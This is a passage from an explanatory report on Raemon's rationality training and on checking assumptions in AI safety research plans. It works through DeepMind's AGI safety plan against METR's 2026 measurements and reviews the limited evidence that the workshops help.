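The first three researchers said something very similar, but people who tried the exercise elsewhere often didn't. The sessions also don't show a flinch, because Raemon's players looked at the level for a while before they called it impossible, and nobody recorded whether they had turned away from a harder line of thought. Carol's assumption is also of a different kind, since she can say openly that she is studying a simplified problem without misjudging any probabilities, whereas the players gave a doubtful claim about the actual level a 70% chance of being true. The puzzle results also don't support Wentworth's main remedy, which is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist.

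Two readers reassessed Wentworth's essay in LessWrong's annual review, where users vote on posts from the previous year. One voted −4, arguing that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct decision to work on tractable problems. The other voted +4 and found the account of flinching insightful, but disliked the assumption that good research must start from the big problem and work backwards. This reader thought people with well-developed curiosity and research taste could do great alignment work without directly trying to solve alignment.

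In January 2025, Dmitry Vaintrob, a former mathematician, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the puzzles. Vaintrob argued that if planning a whole level in advance is so hard, people should avoid having to solve complex problems in one shot, and should work to keep AI from becoming such a problem. Vaintrob was responding to a writer who had spent weeks looking for a clear and convincing plan that covered all of AI safety and had found none. Vaintrob thought the search was a mistake because nobody yet knows what advanced AI will look like, so a complete plan would tie researchers to today's ideas. Vaintrob saw this as a streetlight effect in itself, since the planner relies only on what is already known.

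Raemon replied that real plans won't cover everything from start to finish, and that "plans are worthless, but planning is essential". In Raemon's view, researchers should still have a clear story about how their work fits into something that solves the hard parts, and should expect to revise it. Vaintrob largely agreed, and said the criticism had really been aimed at later responses that told alignment researchers to get better at solving puzzles in one go.

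Vaintrob also questioned what the exercise measures, using an example from school chess. Young players take the rule against touching pieces while thinking very seriously, but strong players in friendly games move the pieces freely to show each other ideas, since they could follow the positions in their heads anyway. Vaintrob considers keeping track of a long sequence of moves a beginner's skill and thinks science advances mainly through better intuitions and ideas. A person could therefore fail at planning a level because they lose track of the blocks, which would be weak evidence about their research. That difficulty doesn't excuse a 70% forecast, since people who struggle to keep track of a plan have more reason to doubt it.

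Raemon's essay became eligible for the same annual review at the end of 2025. One reader praised it as the most concrete post in Raemon's series on feedback loops, and liked that Raemon had tried a simple experiment to test some assumptions. The reader also said that, since reading it, they more often remembered to check their own thinking for hope.

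## Checking a long-term plan, and whether the training works

Raemon's essay ends with a loose list of habits that make him more hopeful about a researcher. He admits he has no result yet that would let him say "okay this clearly helps". These habits, plus one from his other posts, form a check that a planner can do on paper. Raemon doesn't rank them, so the order here is this report's.

1. List everything that has to go right for the plan to pay off.
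2. List the assumptions about the world behind those things.
3. For each assumption, ask what you would do if it were false.
4. Write cruxy predictions, and record them.
5. Keep two or three plans that you believe in.
6. Talk to mentors who disagree with you and with each other.
7. Look again for ways to raise the odds.

### From the goal back to the assumptions

A tool for detecting deception in AI systems can prevent a disaster only if it works, companies use it, and someone acts on its warnings. Expecting it to work also assumes that deception in much stronger systems will leave traces the tool can read. A researcher who looks only at the tool's accuracy on today's systems can work for years without thinking about the other conditions or this assumption.

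*Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* recommends backchaining for checking a long-term plan. The planner describes what the world would look like if they succeeded, tries to come up with two other versions of success, and then works out what would have to happen just before each one. One complete path from present resources to the goal is enough. Raemon thinks a startup founder can sometimes just follow whatever seems promising, but that only a narrow set of outcomes would count as success against extinction risks. The planner's lists of outcomes and steps will still omit whatever they haven't thought of, and a tidy list can make the gaps harder to notice, as the fault-tree study found.

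Raemon calls the third step "staring into the abyss", which includes grieving for assumptions that turn out to be illusions. In an essay from February 2026, he suggests that planners ask themselves what they would do if they looked back and found that their current decision definitely wasn't going to work. The answer doesn't have to be justifiable, but the exercise is useless if they name a respectable fallback they would never take. Planners who have a real answer have less reason to inflate the assumption behind their plan, because they would still have something to do if it failed.

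Raemon also suggests that a sign of really understanding a problem is that you would be very surprised if any other answer were true. He learned this from the physics problems in *Thinking Physics*. At first he checked the answer once he felt fairly sure and couldn't think of anything else to do, and he was wrong more often than right. Later he built a model of one problem that was clear enough to meet this standard. He still made mistakes after that, mostly from impatience, but he could tell which parts of his model were vague.

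A planner can apply this to an assumption by writing down the alternatives and asking whether each would be a surprise. The puzzle players who called their assumption unlikely would have failed this test immediately. The test is less reliable for someone who is sincerely certain of a wrong model, and in a real plan the planner has to come up with the alternatives.

### Predictions that could change the plan

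Raemon's main advice in *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions* (2024) is to start from the decision. He used to predict things that were easy to observe but only loosely related to what he cared about. Now he first asks what would change his mind about what to do, even if the answer is vague, and then looks for a way to observe it.

Ten days before a workshop in 2024, Raemon and a colleague each wrote predictions. The colleague asked whether, six months later, a participant would have set a ten-minute timer to brainstorm strategies. Raemon asked whether people would pay enough to support the workshops and whether his boss would want the project to continue. He expected the first workshop to have plenty of problems, so a bad result on the colleague's question wouldn't have stopped him. A lack of paying customers might have, so he put questions about price on the feedback form. The colleague had a different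 crux, because they thought funding would be fairly easy to get and worried more about whether the training would affect people.

Some cruxes are too vague to predict at first. The February 2026 essay suggests looking for the point where the decision changes. Someone who expects a project to take a month can ask whether they would still do it if it took a year, then six months, then three. If the answer changes at about three months, the useful prediction is whether the project will take longer than that. Where nothing is measurable, Raemon predicts whether he will think in a year that the choice was "pretty clearly correct", since "probably correct" would fit almost any outcome.

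The question can help before any result comes in. While writing the post, Raemon asked himself what it would achieve and realised he didn't expect many readers to act on it. He then added a direct request that they make a couple of predictions.

Recording predictions takes longer to become useful. If a planner's 70% forecasts actually come true half the time, about 10 out of 20 will come true. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about 5% of the time, so 20 results are just about enough to reveal the problem. A planner who makes one such forecast a month needs 20 months to collect them. By 2026 Raemon was advising people to get good at finding cruxes before worrying much about recording, since most of the short-term benefit comes from the question. That is sensible for a busy person, but someone who keeps no record can easily misremember a failed 70% forecast as a "maybe".

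Raemon warns against "fake work", meaning predictions that sound defensible but don't affect any decision. AI safety researchers also have to settle for predicting intermediate results, and the link between those results and safety is still an assumption. Raemon wrote that he had not yet shown that the technique is valuable, and that fewer than half of the ideas that felt this promising to him had worked out.

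### Other plans and other people

Raemon finds that people with only one plan can easily get tunnel vision and not notice that it is doomed. Having two plans helps, but people may then judge every piece of evidence by which of the two it favours. Having three makes it more natural to think of a fourth. He wants people to actually believe in each plan, and likes at least one to be quite different from the others.

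Alternative plans give little protection if they share a weak point. If two plans depend on the same assumption, and it has a 20% chance of being true, both will fail at least 80% of the time, however different they look. Comparing the plans' assumptions as well as their methods is therefore worthwhile.

Mentors with different views can teach a researcher lessons they would otherwise have to learn from their own mistakes, and someone who doesn't share an assumption has no reason to protect it. But the mentors haven't seen which research keeps a superintelligent system safe either. *Feedbackloop-First Rationality* observes that the most respected alignment researchers disagree deeply about many foundational issues, so a planner can always find one who approves. Asking each mentor which assumption they would reject and what evidence would change their mind probably helps more than asking for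 approval.

In the last step, Raemon asks whether he would be surprised if the plan failed. If not, he improves it and asks again. He also imagines that the project has been a resounding success a year from now and lists everything he would see, which often suggests work he hadn't planned. Optimism can return at this step, because each improvement is a reason to raise the estimate but may also add a new assumption. The planner should therefore repeat the second and third steps for anything new.

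### An example: Google DeepMind's safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan published by Google's AI laboratory, makes part of this check easy because it lists five background assumptions and explains what each implies for the work. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues find it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030. They plan to train AI systems to do what their developers intend, and to use monitoring and access controls to prevent severe harm if the training fails.

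The table applies the third and fourth steps of the check to two of their assumptions. It is an illustration, not Raemon's verdict on the plan.

| Assumption | Observation that would count against it | What the plan would then need |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep making progress by the current methods: more computing power and data, learning and search, and better algorithms | Progress stalls for a year or more while spending on computing and research keeps growing | Little that is new, since the danger would recede along with the progress |
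| The same | The leading systems make little use of learning | A fundamental rethink |
| General capabilities will not jump suddenly when computing, data and research effort grow gradually | A model built with slightly more of these goes from near chance to over 90% on many unrelated tasks | Much wider safety margins, and protection against abilities nobody has seen yet |

The responses to the first assumption's failure come from the plan itself. On the second assumption, Shah and colleagues accept some sudden gains if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. They found only a few cases of a model going from chance-level performance to over 90% on a task. Their two examples each concerned a single task and involved roughly a tenfold or larger increase in computing power. They admit that if progress were unpredictable enough, adequate protection would become economically infeasible.

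Evidence from late 2026 strongly favours the first assumption. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's earlier measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original measurements showed time horizons doubling every four months, and the update found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Much of the gain in coding and mathematics also comes from a current method, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success.

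The time horizons can't settle the second assumption, because Shah and colleagues deliberately define a jump relative to inputs, not calendar time. If AI systems do more of the research, research effort has gone up, so one would expect faster progress under the assumption. METR has also studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

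Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, attributes some of the speed-up to progress becoming easier to make, for example through reinforcement learning. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he argues that a given amount of effort therefore produced more than expected. He thinks this difference is small if AI labour explains most of the speed-up. A large difference would count against the assumption.

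This makes the second assumption hard to test, because someone could explain almost any sudden gain by saying that AI must have done more of the research. A cruxy prediction requires measuring the research effort separately and stating in advance how much progress it should produce. Outsiders are badly placed to do that. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

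Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety, because humans alone couldn't keep up. Their plan therefore also depends on AI becoming good at safety research about as early as it becomes good at making AI more capable, which isn't among the plan's five listed assumptions. The November results give some reason to doubt that this will happen. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

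Two kinds of task are limited evidence, and models are improving quickly. But these results matter more to the plan than the doubling time does, and they suggest a cruxy prediction. For example, DeepMind could estimate the chance that METR's staff will find at least a quarter of AI-designed tests useful by the end of 2027. If the staff find fewer of them useful, and AI keeps speeding up capabilities research, the plan would need more human researchers or slower development.

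In March 2025, Raemon challenged Anthropic over an assumption of this kind. He put the chance that aligning superhuman AI is really hard at 60% or more, and argued that even a 15% chance of needing a pause of 10 to 30 years would make it "pretty crazy" to race as Anthropic does. By his account, people at Anthropic say that alignment may be hard, and the company has signalled that it might need to slow down for 6 to 12 months. He said it nevertheless wants to stay at the frontier to influence policy and use roughly human-level AI to help with alignment. He suspected that its staff had biased reasons for thinking the risk low, but conceded that making a decisive case against them had been harder than he expected.

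### Does the training work?

Raemon began the training project in 2023 with *Feedbackloop-First Rationality*. In this method, people practise on hard exercises with clear answers, work out afterwards how they could have thought better, and then look for exercises closer to their real work. They also start from their jobs and ask which skills they need and how they could get feedback on them. Raemon considers better feedback more important than getting the exercises right.

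Raemon hopes that skills learned on puzzles will transfer to research, but his *Rationality Research Report* (2024) concedes that transfer seems very hard to achieve and that the demonstrations he had heard of were weak. Even within one kind of problem, he needed 40 hours over two weeks to get noticeably better at *Thinking Physics*. He guesses that ordinary intelligence tests miss a slower skill that matters on problems long enough to need planning, and that this skill may be easier to train.

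The best evidence so far on participants' plans comes from a four-day workshop in 2024, described in *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report*. Nine people came and two dropped out. Eight ratings of how worthwhile the workshop was, compared with what else people could have been doing, averaged 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "about the same", and none was below 4. Participants said the most they would have paid was about $800 on average.

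Those are good ratings for a first attempt, but they measure satisfaction, and they came from people who had chosen to spend four days there. Raemon had also wanted participants to leave with better plans, and he thinks nobody made a major change to a long-term plan. Two people had spent much of the time on how they make plans, and said they basically no longer had a concrete one. Another realised that they badly needed a vacation. Raemon wasn't sure a major change was a realistic goal for one workshop, since his own plans had taken about three weeks to change significantly. He concluded that a mature version of the workshop would need follow-up coaching.

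The research lead from Timaeus attended a later version of the workshop in October 2024, which Raemon had shortened to two and a half days. The biggest benefit for them was a reminder to step back and notice what they were doing. They had practised skills deliberately for years but had become too busy to keep examining their own habits, and they left intending to practise running research projects deliberately too. They strongly recommended the next workshop. The report is encouraging, but it comes from someone who already liked the approach and was written too soon to show any effect on their research.

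A commenter on that account objected that deliberate practice works best when it closely resembles the real task, whereas the workshop mostly used simple problems with clear feedback. The commenter wasn't sure that planning a *Baba Is You* level is like planning anything useful. They would be convinced if the techniques helped people get unstuck on big problems they had been stuck on for a while.

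Raemon replied that after about six months of dedicated practice he basically never felt stuck on impossible-looking problems, but that this wasn't much evidence because it is very easy to be deluded about one's own approach. He also said that six months earlier he had given himself a 10% chance of now suggesting to Lightcone colleagues that they make several plans and pick the best. He had done so several times in the previous week, which shows that the habit lasted but not that the plans got better. He aimed to double Lightcone's productivity within 12 months, in a way that would be obvious to outsiders, and didn't know whether he would succeed.

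A controlled experiment could test transfer more directly, and Raemon sketched one in 2023. A large group would spend a few months on hard problems from very different fields, each person taking the fields in a random order. If people who reached a problem late in the programme did better on it than people who started with it, their practice in the other fields had probably helped. A control group would skip the programme. Raemon also wanted other people to write test questions in fields he knew nothing about, so that he couldn't teach to the test.

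In early 2025 Raemon still thought such an experiment was the right goal, though it would be expensive and take up a lot of smart people's time. He noticed that critics tended to either ask why he hadn't run a randomised trial or complain that a proper one would cost too much. He now thinks it matters more to help people track whether the training improves their daily work, because a trial measures only the average effect on a group, not whether the training is worthwhile for a particular person.

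He is right about that limitation, but someone deciding whether to attend has no results of their own yet, so the average would be their best starting point. Tracking one's own work also can't easily separate the effect of training from that of ordinary experience, and people who have spent days on a method have a motive to believe it helped. A reviewer of the 2023 post suggested an easier test, checking after a year or two on both the students and people who considered attending but didn't. The students might have been more motivated from the start, so it would be better to assign places by lottery whenever a workshop has too many applicants.

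Another reviewer, writing about *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*, was glad that Raemon had done this work "even though it seems he hasn't continued it". Raemon has at least continued writing about it, with a July 2025 essay on preparing for problems that take several hard steps of thought and the February 2026 essay on finding cruxes. In the February essay, he relies on his own experience and gives no measurements of whether the training works. He describes Lightcone as trying to solve confusing long-term problems with confusing long-term methods, and says it is unclear whether any of the methods work.
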